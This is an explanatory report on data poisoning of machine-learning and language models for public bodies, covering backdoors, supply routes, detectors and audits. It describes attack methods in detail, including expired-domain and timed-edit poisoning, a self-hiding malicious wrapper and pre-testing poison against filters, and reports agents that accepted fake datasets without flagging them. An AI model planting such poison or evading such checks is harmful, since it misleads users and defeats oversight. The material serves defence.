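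The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, which is closer in size to a model an agency might train itself. The team put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch then made the classifier mistake other digits for a 7 in 9.8% of tests. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this rate to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues built their datasets to study this effect, and it has limits. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 in one series of tests. When poison became extremely scarce, more clean data weakened the backdoor again. They also cite earlier work in which dilution worked. In one case, an attack on human ratings of a model's answers failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. Clean data can therefore weaken a backdoor, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, and a developer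 who doesn't know what the poison looks like can't tell which to expect.

### False medical information

An attack can also do harm without any trigger. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical articles in The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They trained models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters, the larger ones on about 105 billion tokens. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens with misinformation was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors. For vaccines, 2,000 false articles led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content, according to the paper's figures as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

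The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests of medical language models, so a health service that relied on those tests would not have detected the poisoning. The team caught 91.9% of harmful content by checking the models' output against a database of established medical relationships.

This study is often cited beside the 250-document result, but it measured a different effect, a modest increase in errors across ordinary questions. Its training data also held a great deal of accurate medical text. The study treats the amount of poison needed as a share of the training data. A passage quoted in Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* estimates that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, twenty times the 2,000 used in the experiment. If the number needed were constant, 2,000 would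 still be enough. Nobody appears to have tested whether the number or the share matters for misinformation without a trigger, but the competition from accurate text is a reason to think that the share matters more here than for backdoors.

### Models trained on tables of records

The 2025 study tested only language models, so its figure of 250 poisoned examples does not apply to the fraud-risk model. An attack on one chosen record can need far fewer.

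*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes tests on three standard methods for tables of records. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, each of which sorts records into small groups. In five of the datasets, a single poisoned row changed the forest's answer for 94% to 100% of the target records. For CatBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of earlier ones, one row changed between 23% and 100% of the answers, and five rows changed at least 97%.

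Even five poisoned rows changed logistic regression's answer for at most 3% of targets in four of the datasets, though they changed it for 35% in the fifth. Logistic regression spreads each record's influence over weights that all records share, whereas a tree can put a few poisoned rows and their target in a group almost by themselves. Across all the datasets, a single poisoned row failed to change the random forest's answer for 16 targets, and each of these had an exact duplicate in the data with the true label. This fits the view that clean data protects a case only when it is relevant to that case.

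The share of training data that is poisoned matters more when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports the damage to a tree-based malware detector by the percentage of training data poisoned. Its training sets held at most 2,000 files, so the results don't show what the same number of poisoned files would do in a larger set. But an attacker who wants widespread errors has to outweigh honest records throughout the data, so the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the dataset.

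Even for a backdoor in logistic regression, the software's settings can make the poisoned share of the data matter again. Many programs penalize large weights to stop the model from relying too much on rare facts. If the program averages the errors over all records before adding a fixed penalty, each poisoned record has less influence relative to the penalty as the file grows. If it sums the errors instead, as the loss L in the earlier formula does, each record keeps its full influence.

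### What a public body can infer

An agency that trains its own model should compare the number of records an outsider could supply with the size of the smallest group the model scores differently. Six false records were enough for an attack on 40 people who rent out a room, and the total of 200,000 claims is almost irrelevant to such an attack. More genuine data on that group will help. An agency that moves from logistic regression to a random forest for better accuracy may also make it easier for someone to change the result of a single claim.

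For a model it fine-tunes, an agency should assume that between fifty and a thousand poisoned examples could be enough. At the benefits agency, a thousand would be 0.1% of the 1,000,000 bought documents. Applying the range to a collection this large is an extrapolation, because the largest dataset in the 2025 fine-tuning tests was a tenth of the size, but nothing in the results suggests that a larger one would be safer. Removing documents is a better defence than adding them. If the collection contains 250 poisoned documents and the agency drops half of it at random, about 125 will remain. Dropping the sources it knows least about would probably remove more of them.

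An agency that buys a model cannot count or dilute the poisoned examples in its training data, and it should not expect its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. Good scores on ordinary tests are weak evidence that a model is clean, since the poisoned models in studies by Hu and colleagues and by Alber and colleagues matched clean ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance advises buyers to ask suppliers to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data. A supplier that had never checked its data could truthfully certify this, so the agency should also ask what the supplier checked and how.

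## How poisoned data reaches a public body

An attacker who has written 250 poisoned documents, or ten false fraud records, still has to get them into someone else's training data. Most research skips this step because the researchers own the dataset and insert the poison themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of earlier papers had assumed access to the data, and they looked for ways an outsider could get it.

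| Route | What the attacker must control | What closes or narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed web addresses | A domain that a dataset's list still points to | Comparing each file with a code recorded when the address was listed |
| Scheduled copies of a site | One page, for minutes or hours before the copy | Copying in random order, or waiting for corrections |
| The open web | A website, or a comment box on someone else's | Leaving out sources nobody can vouch for |
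| Public submissions | The means to send many forms | Keeping technical records of how each one arrived |
| Retrieval stores | One document in the store, or a page it searches | Limiting who can add documents and which sites count |
| Agents that choose datasets | An account on a data-sharing site | An audit before use, or a list of approved datasets |
| Files around a model | The scripts and settings delivered with it | Reviewing and fixing them as one would any software |
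| Suppliers and insiders | An account with legitimate access | A second person's approval, and a log the first cannot edit |

### Web addresses that change hands

Many large image datasets are published as lists that give each image's web address and caption, because distributing the images themselves would be expensive and might breach privacy or copyright law. Users download the images from those addresses, sometimes years later.

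Split-view poisoning exploits the delay between listing images and downloading them. The compiler saw one image at an address, and a later downloader receives another. Website owners only rent their domain names, so when an owner stops paying, an attacker can buy the name and serve any image at the old address without breaking into anything, while the caption in the list stays the same.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of that list and 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of faces. Older lists are cheaper to poison because more of their domains have expired, but a new list can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and some of its domains expired in that time. On the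 day it appeared in 2022, $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether anyone still downloaded these datasets by buying six expired domains for each of ten lists and logging the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and trained a model on the result. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time.

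The team also searched two of the datasets for real attacks, looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. It found no malicious domains. The closest match belonged to a speculator who had replaced every image with an advertisement.

The remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes, so that downloaders can discard anything that doesn't match. This stops the attack but also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their originals. Many of the other 1.8 million had probably only been resized or saved in a new format. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, but three large ones released after the paper first appeared do not. A public body that wants to use such a dataset would do better to get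 a copy from someone who downloaded it early, if the law allows.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Developers train on complete copies of Wikipedia rather than the live site. In 2022, Wikipedia made these copies on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will rarely get into a training set. In an attack called frontrunning, the attacker makes the edit just before the article is copied. A volunteer may correct the article soon afterwards, but the copy keeps the false version.

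The attacker has to know when the copying program will reach a given article. The program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, published its starting time. If the program reached an article nine hours into one run, it would reach that article about nine hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues found such predictions were usually right to within half an hour. Allowing for further uncertainty about the true copying times, they assumed an attacker could predict the time to within an hour, and about 32% of corrections took longer than an hour.

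"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in a single copy of English Wikipedia. The researchers made no edits, and they accept that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure. The estimate is still useful for comparing languages. It ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% for the other Wikipedias they studied, with a median of 8.2%, so a public body that works in a smaller language may rely on a more exposed source.

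This attack costs almost nothing. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them, by the paper's estimate. Holding each copy back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would catch about 90% of the edits that editors eventually reverse, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Neither measure does much to protect articles that few people read, which probably include those on the details of a housing benefit.

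### What has changed since 2023

Attackers may no longer need to buy a domain or time an edit. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined the comment boxes under ordinary web pages. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches a training set as

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

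= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a dataset, but most of those 190,000 have no comment box. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or 6,300 of them, which a program that posts automatically could easily handle. However, the comments in the study averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens, so 250 comments may not be enough to have the same effect.

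Graf and colleagues simulated the comments on stored pages to avoid harming real sites. They also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models' preferences shifted towards the favoured company. Later training on clean conversations removed most of the effect in the larger models, and less than 15% of it remained in one with 709 million parameters.

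Researchers have also found contamination outside the laboratory. Some website owners run crawler tarpits, programs that answer an AI company's crawler with an endless maze of generated pages. Others serve the deliberately faulty text and code that Poison Fountain supplies. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the output of such tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive from which developers build training sets. They found 564 distinct documents from three sites that people had disclosed on Reddit. One tarpit page had also got into FineWeb, a published training dataset.

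One page is very unlikely to change a model, and many tarpit owners only want to waste a crawler's time, not poison its data. The study's results on filtering are more worrying, because the filters check whether a document looks like good text or code, and a competent attacker can make sure that it does. Of the code samples from Poison Fountain, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed a standard set of filters for training code, close to the 95.0% for real code. A trivial change in punctuation raised the survival rate of tarpit text from 16.4% to 91.9%.

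### Responses from the public

In late 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping. It received 118,756 responses and concluded that automated programs had sent 90,835 of them, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). That left 27,921 for officials to analyse.

Nearly all the false responses were about whether to restrict disposable vapes. Of the 90,835, all but two answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on a study in *Tobacco Control*. Removing the false responses reversed the apparent result. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that four in five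 valid respondents supported restrictions. The researchers could not independently check the department's classification or identify the sender.

News coverage described the senders as AI bots, but the official response mentions only "automated programmes". The false responses consisted entirely of ticked boxes, so producing them did not require a language model. The department analysed individuals' written comments with topic modelling software, which groups answers by the words they share. The false responses bypassed this analysis because the bots had left the comment boxes empty.

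Suppose the department had instead trained a model on all the responses to predict who supports restrictions. If every valid respondent answered the question, support in the training data would fall from 80% to about 19%, and a model that used no other facts would give everyone that score. A model that used more facts would be wrong about a smaller group. The bots gave social media as the way they had heard about the consultation. If 5,000 genuine respondents had also heard that way, and 80% of them supported restrictions, the model would give people who heard through social media a score of only about 4%. Its scores for everyone else would stay roughly correct, which would make the error harder to notice.

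The sender presumably wanted to influence ministers, not a model, so this was fraud on a consultation rather than data poisoning.

A submission can also mislead through a single field. The form on Regulations.gov, the US government's site for comments on proposed rules, used to ask how many people a comment with an attachment represented, and the site added the answer to its public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a live docket, where the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had earlier cited 500,000 comments on a federal grants rule that had received about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question in September 2026. Any model trained to treat the total as a measure of public interest would have learned from a number that commenters could inflate.

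Written comments are becoming easier to produce in bulk. *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (Cohn, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the US tax authority and the Treasury were receiving an overwhelming number of comments, many of them AI-generated. *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported the same trend in companies' replies to agencies' market research. A real person may have used a chatbot to express a real opinion, so an agency that deleted everything written with AI would discard the views of some of the people it had asked.

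The UK department identified the bot responses by how they arrived. Their data did not fit the path a person would follow through the form, and many were duplicates sent rapidly from a few internet addresses. If a consultation team gives a model's trainers only the answers, the trainers do not get this evidence. These checks would also catch much less if a better-resourced sender varied the responses and spread them over many addresses.

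### Documents that a system looks up

A false passage planted in a retrieval store can affect a model's answers within minutes, without any retraining, because the model reads retrieved passages when it answers. Documents on other subjects offer little protection. If one planted document among the benefits agency's 5,000 closely matches questions about lodgers, the model may read it every time someone asks such a question. Removing the document does not correct the answers that caseworkers have already used.

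Systems that search the web draw on a much larger store that strangers can write to. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examines programs that search for sources and write reports from them. In ordinary use, pages where members of the public can post made up 16.7% of the addresses one system retrieved (368 of 2,200), 18.7% for another (935 of 5,007) and 23.4% for a third (244 of 1,043). The experiment then altered the content of such pages and checked whether a planted name appeared in the finished reports. The percentages measure how often an attacker would have a chance, not how often an attack would succeed, because a system may retrieve a page and ignore it.

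The agency's assistant searches only guidance written by policy staff, so an outsider would need an insider's help to poison that guidance. That protection is lost if someone connects the assistant to the web or to a shared mailbox that receives claimants' letters.

### Agents that choose their own datasets

In a closely related attack, an attacker places a corrupted copy of a dataset among those an AI agent can find when asked to research a question. The agent may analyse the copy and write up the answer before any person has looked at the data. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested this attack and reports its success rates.

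The researchers chose five topics, among them hiring discrimination, the safety of self-driving vehicles and police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia. For each topic, they took a real dataset and made two false versions, one that contradicted the original finding and one that exaggerated it. They altered or added records, wrote misleading descriptions and put each version on a data-sharing site such as GitHub or Kaggle. The copies were private but looked public to the agents. Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) worked on each topic with three differently worded requests, none of which mentioned a dataset. Each combination of agent, topic, false version and request was run five times, for a total of 450 runs.

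The agents retrieved the false dataset in 84.22% of runs. The final write-up presented the false finding without a caveat in 49.56% of runs, and the agent flagged the manipulation in only 6%. Gemini CLI was misled most often (62.0%), followed by Claude Code (55.3%) and Codex (31.3%). Some agents that retrieved both the real and the false datasets criticised the method behind the real one and accepted the false one. Some also credited the false dataset with merits its description never mentioned, such as pre-registration, which means that the researchers published their study plan in advance.

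An attacker therefore needs little more than a free account and a plausible description. The main uncertainty is how often an agent doing a real search would find the false copy among everything else on these sites.

The team then tried two defences. Instructing the agent to behave as a rigorous, critical scientist reduced full success to 16.67%. Adding a provenance audit reduced it to zero. The audit had five parts: a search for papers that cite the dataset, a check for signs of use such as downloads, a test for statistical oddities, a comparison with related datasets, and a warning about poisoning. Each condition had 150 runs, so zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The agents still used the false dataset in 40% of the audited runs, but always with a caveat or a warning. The most useful clues were disagreement with other datasets and crude statistical faults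 such as impossible values, though a more careful forger could avoid the crude faults.

The agents in this experiment only read the data, so their weights did not change. If an analyst at the benefits agency asked an agent to find extra data for the fraud-risk model and then trained the model on that data, that would be data poisoning in the strict sense.

### The files around a model

A wrapper is a script that prepares a language model's input and tidies its output, and a settings file controls how it does this. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows that a malicious developer can use these two files to change a system's answers without changing the model's weights, its training data or the system prompt.

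The wrapper contains a hidden marker. The settings file contains two codes, one computed from the marker with a secret key and the other from the wrapper's text. Whenever the system runs, the wrapper recomputes both codes. If both match the stored codes, it alters the finished answer. Otherwise, it passes the answer on unchanged. Someone who scans the settings file sees only codes that look meaningless. Any substantial edit to the wrapper changes the second code and switches the attack off, so an investigator who edits a copy may see only normal behaviour.

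Arif and colleagues tested the method on fifteen models, some open and some available only through a company's service. The range matters little because the wrapper edits the answer after the model has produced it, whichever model that is. The secret key is an obstacle because it is not in the published files, so somebody has to supply it on the machine where the system runs. That would be difficult for a stranger who uploads a tampered bundle to a public site, but a contractor who installs the agency's assistant could do it as part of the job.

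Neither searching the training data nor checking the weights would find this attack. The paper proposes software that verifies the wrapper and records what it does during use. Reading the wrapper carefully should also help, since it must contain the instruction to alter finished answers.

### Suppliers and insiders

Attackers have repeatedly reached many organisations by compromising one supplier. In the SolarWinds breach, discovered in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in a routine software update and gained access to several US federal agencies. In 2024, a contributor who had spent years winning the trust of the volunteers behind xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, turned out to have planted a backdoor in it. A compromised component of PyTorch, which many developers use to build machine-learning models, could steal login keys from the computers that installed it. Arif and colleagues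 cite all three as precedents. These attacks delivered malicious code rather than poisoned data, but a supplier's base model or a bought dataset reaches its customers in the same way.

An employee of the supplier or the agency can poison data without buying domains or imitating members of the public. Changing five labels would be enough to have people who rent out a room referred to an investigator. The defences for web datasets don't help here, because Carlini and colleagues assume that the people who compile and distribute the data are honest. If an insider changes a file before anyone computes its hash, the hash will match the poisoned version.

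Nearly every poisoning experiment gives the attacker an insider's access to the data, so the results apply better to a dishonest employee than to a stranger, and there is little need for special experiments on insiders. If every label change needs a second person's approval, an insider needs an accomplice or a colleague who approves changes without looking at them.

### Data corruption as a strategy of states

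A government's data is also a target for other governments. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) note that armed forces in the United States, Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems that inform military decisions. In *The Data Is the Target*, a November article for the national-security publication Lawfare, they argue that AI analysis of large amounts of data "opens the door to data corruption as a military strategy", and that this could have profound implications for civilian uses of data.

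The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from a centre at the US military academy at West Point, argues that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' AI data. A later post, the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026*, warns that because military and civilian bodies share and reuse datasets, poisoned data meant for a targeting system could spread to humanitarian or civil systems that nobody intended to attack. A conflict could therefore harm a civil agency that has no part in it, perhaps through a shared map or a purchased set of satellite images.

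These arguments concern what states could gain, and the evidence that any state has poisoned data is much weaker. INSS, an Israeli research institute, calls data poisoning a major strategic vulnerability, but that is an assessment of risk. OODA Loop's *Information integrity is a national security must* relays reports that Russia is trying to fill the web with false material for AI systems to learn. Even if the reports are right, the material may not affect a government's model, because filters, later training and competing true text could each reduce its influence.

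An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear whether the US Department of Defense has encountered data poisoning in its own systems. It also says the UK AI Security Institute has published evidence of hostile content in the training data of widely used models. The institute's best-known work on the subject, the 250-document study, does not show this, because the researchers wrote the poisoned documents themselves and trained their own models on them.

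Two of the attacks described here are known to have hit governments, the flood of false consultation responses in the UK and the SolarWinds breach. Neither is known to have corrupted a model's training data. The studies of web datasets, retrieval, agents and wrappers show what attackers could do, but none documents a government model that learned from poisoned data. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none, because an agency could be running a model with a backdoor without knowing it.

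## Detecting poisoned data and limiting its effect

An agency that suspects poisoning can search its training data for bad records or test the finished model for unintended behaviour. It can also use training methods that limit the effect of a few bad records, which helps even if nobody finds them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend removing suspicious records before every round of training and combining the outputs of several models. They also concede that filtering web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor" for which they cannot yet prescribe precise methods.

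### How the main detectors work

The basic methods date from before 2025, and researchers developed many of them for image classifiers.

An outlier test flags records that differ from the rest. For a table of claims, one option is an isolation forest, a 2008 method that repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each record from the others. A 19-year-old claimant with eleven children would take only a few splits to separate. For text, the usual measure is perplexity, which is how unpredictable a document is to a separate language model. The filter removes the least predictable documents, such as an ordinary paragraph that ends in gibberish. Neither test would find the ten false fraud records about people who rent out a room, because a sensible attacker would copy ordinary claims and change only the label.

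Comparing activations can expose records that look ordinary one at a time. Activations are the numbers that a model's internal nodes produce as it processes an input. In the digit classifier described earlier, a white patch could make other digits pass for a 7. Such a classifier recognises a real 7 by its shape and a patched 3 by its patch, so the two images produce different activations even though the answer is the same. Activation clustering, from 2018, trains a model on the suspect data, collects the activations for all records with a given label and sorts them into two clusters. A small, separate cluster suggests poison. Spectral signatures, from the same year, gives each record a score

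sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

where rᵢ is the list of activations for record i, r̄ is the average for that label, and v is the direction in which the activations vary most. The defender deletes the highest-scoring records and trains again. Both methods assume that the poisoned records are the most distinctive minority within a label. If the main difference among honest claims is that a few come from students, the agency could end up deleting the students.

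Influence methods estimate how much each training record contributed to a particular answer. The direct way is to delete one record, retrain and compare the results, but the benefits agency would have to train its fraud-risk model 200,000 times to cover every claim. An approximation avoids this. Deleting record z from n training records would raise the loss on answer t by about

(1/n) · gₜᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

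Here g_z and gₜ are the gradients of the loss for the record and the answer, which give the direction and strength of each one's push on the weights. H describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained weights. A large positive result means the record strongly supported the answer.

*Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* introduced a refinement in 2024. The defender takes an input that the poisoned model got wrong, alters it (by blurring an image, for example) and recalculates the influence of each training record. The alteration tends to break the link between the input and the poisoned records, so their influence drops sharply, while the influence of clean records shows no consistent change. The method worked against three attacks on image models, but the defender must already know of an input that the poisoning affected.

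Influence also measures only a record's effect, not whether the record is accurate. In the earlier example, 14 of the 50 claims from people who rent out a room were labeled "fraud", and ten of those labels were wrong. Deleting any one of the 14 lowers the group's score from 28% to 26.5%, whether or not its label is correct. The agency would still have to investigate all 14, though that is far easier than investigating 200,000.

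The last approach is to search the finished model for a trigger. For an image classifier, software finds the smallest patch that moves clean images into each class, and a class that needs a much smaller patch than the others probably has a backdoor. The agency could do something similar by entering each occupation code into the same thousand test claims and seeing which code lowers the scores most. An occupation with little real fraud would also lower them, so someone would need to check the claims behind the result. Triggers that combine several answers are much harder to find, because a form with 20 questions and 50 possible answers to each has 1,000 single answers to try, 475,000 pairs and 142.5 million sets of three. In a language model, the trigger could be any phrase.

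### Screening a million documents

Suppose the agency runs a filter over its 1,000,000 bought documents, 250 of which are poisoned. The filter flags 99% of the poisoned documents (its detection rate) and 1% of the clean ones (its false-alarm rate).

- Poisoned documents flagged: 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248
- Clean documents flagged: 0.01 × 999,750 ≈ 9,998

The filter flags about 10,250 documents, of which about 1 in 41 is poisoned, and misses two or three poisoned documents. Checking the flagged documents at five minutes each would take about 850 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 4,000.

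The agency could delete all the flagged documents without reading them and lose only 1% of its clean text. That would leave two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than any of the fine-tuning attacks described earlier needed. A filter that caught 90% of the poisoned documents would leave 25, which is riskier because 20 poisoned examples were enough under one training setting in the study by Souly and colleagues.

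Deletion is harder to justify for the fraud-risk model. Claims that look unusual often come from people with unusual circumstances, and a model trained without those claims would probably score these people less accurately.

### What recent tests found

The 99% in this calculation is an assumption, and a filter's real detection rate depends on the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested the same two filters on different kinds of poison. One compared the frequency of each word with its frequency in an ordinary dataset. The other used a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, to list suspicious themes in a sample of the data and flag examples that matched them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on poison hidden in training data presented as a way to raise a model's exam scores.

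| Filter | Poison | Poison caught | Clean examples flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Examples with an odd trigger word | 100% | 0% | Draganov and colleagues |
| Language model | Examples with an odd trigger word | 100% | 6.0% | Draganov and colleagues |
| Word frequency | Text from a model with a hidden preference | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% | Draganov and colleagues |
| Language model | Text from a model with a hidden preference | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% | Draganov and colleagues |
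| High perplexity | Exam questions with a backdoor | 2.8% | 5% at most | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* |
| High perplexity | Examples triggered by meaning, not by a set word | 0% | 5% at most | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* |

Some of these results are worse than chance. Deleting 5% of the data at random would remove about 5% of the poison, which is more than the perplexity filter caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. At the language-model filter's best detection rate for the hidden preference, the agency would get about 78,000 flags and find three of its 250 poisoned documents.

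The perplexity filter failed because the poisoned questions were more predictable than the clean ones. The same study ranked examples by their loss after two rounds of training on the poisoned data, on the theory that poisoned examples would be harder to learn. In two of the three datasets, every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one. A filter for unusually easy examples would have separated them perfectly in those two datasets, but a defender has to choose whether to remove high-loss or low-loss examples before knowing what the poison looks like, and many legitimate documents, such as standard letters, are also easy to predict.

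Attackers can also test their poisoned data against a filter before they release it. Draganov and colleagues ran GPT-5.1-mini over their own data three times and discarded every example in which it detected any hint of the hidden preference. As expected, a filter built on the same model then found almost nothing. A real attacker could do the same with any filter that is public or for sale.

In a clean-label attack, the only sign is a pattern across many records, such as a sudden rise in honest claims with a rare occupation code. An agency would notice this pattern only if it compared groups over time.

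Results are better for retrieval stores, where the poisoned passage is part of the model's input when it answers. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that traces which words most influence an answer. It caught over 90% of attacks on nearly all the models tested at its most sensitive setting, and over 80% at a compromise setting. Other settings kept false alarms below 10%, but even at that rate the detector could raise nearly 100 false alarms a day for an assistant that handled 1,000 honest questions daily.

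An agency shouldn't count on AI agents to notice poisoned data by themselves. When Gyevnár and colleagues tested agents on false research datasets, no combination of agent and request flagged the manipulation in more than 14% of runs. Asking the agent to be more critical did not reliably raise that rate.

### Subliminal learning

Text written by a language model can pass on that model's traits even when the text has no visible connection to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in four steps in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

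1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never received the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

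The student often named the teacher's animal. When that animal was the wolf, one model's rate rose from 8.9% before fine-tuning to as much as 50.4% with its default system prompt, and to 97.9% with a different one. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues described earlier, number lists made a model answer in German through a similar effect.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. The 50.4% figure fell to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt used during fine-tuning. The effect also depended on LoRA, a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. This is only partly reassuring for a public body, because commercial fine-tuning services often use LoRA. In the 2025 experiments, the strongest and most consistent effects occurred on OpenAI's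 service, which does not disclose its fine-tuning method.

The effect occurs with ordinary prose as well as with artificial data such as number lists. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a strong preference for a particular animal to reword existing text without changing its meaning. Training a student model on the reworded text raised its preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same effect with tigers in Llama 3.1, a model in which Nief and colleagues had found no effect from number lists. Finding no effect with one kind of text therefore doesn't show that a model is immune.

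Phantom Transfer turns this into a practical attack. Draganov and colleagues instructed a teacher model to favour the United Kingdom while giving short answers to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns linked to the country ("Parliament", "sterling") or that the language-model check had flagged. The remaining data seemed to teach only brevity. After training on it, GPT-4.1, which comes from a different company than the teacher, named the United Kingdom in 50% of its answers to questions about its favourites, even when the team had also deleted a random tenth of the data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

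Even when the team gave one filter a full description of the attack and its target, GPT-4.1 still named the country 56% of the time. When another model reworded every answer before training, the rate was 44%. A classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison stopped only one of four such attacks. Activation clustering and spectral signatures also failed, but this was not a full test of either method because the team applied them to the output of a general-purpose text model rather than to the poisoned model's own activations. The team did not formally test whether human readers could spot the poison.

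The attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. At the benefits agency, 250 such documents in a million would probably have no effect. The danger comes from a seller that uses one model to generate or rewrite most of a collection. The seller need not be an attacker, because an instruction someone left in the model by mistake could have the same effect.

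Most defences against subliminal learning work only if the defender knows which trait to look for. One, described in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), adds the teacher's instruction to the training examples, which requires knowing that instruction. SALVE, a method from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), offers a way to find it by searching for a readable instruction that would account for the dataset. In the standard experiment, it reliably recovered an instruction that named the teacher's trait. It also detected hidden effects in real data on which answers people prefer. A dataset from thousands of unknown authors would probably be harder to analyse this way, because no single instruction would account for it.

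### Auditing a finished model

A public body that cannot inspect a supplier's training data can still test the supplier's model by asking it questions. Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and used another model to judge the answers. The judge flagged a problem in 100% of tests on models poisoned without a backdoor, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. The questions were much less effective on a backdoored version, in which a preference for Catholicism appeared when the user mentioned Ronald Reagan. A more elaborate automated audit barely distinguished any of the poisoned models from the clean one.

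Comparing a model with the one it came from gives an auditor more information. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) proposes a two-stage method for detecting poisoning that affects a whole task, such as writing summaries, without any trigger. The tests cover 216 poisoned models, most of them fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

The first stage gives the base model and the fine-tuned model the same prompts from 141 tasks. At each word, it compares the probabilities the two models assign to the next one, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

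D = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for each candidate word. D is zero if the models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. The auditor averages D over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages. Fine-tuning on clean data also changes a model, so in the second stage the auditor collects answers to those tasks and looks for phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. If one such phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers, the auditor reports the model as poisoned.

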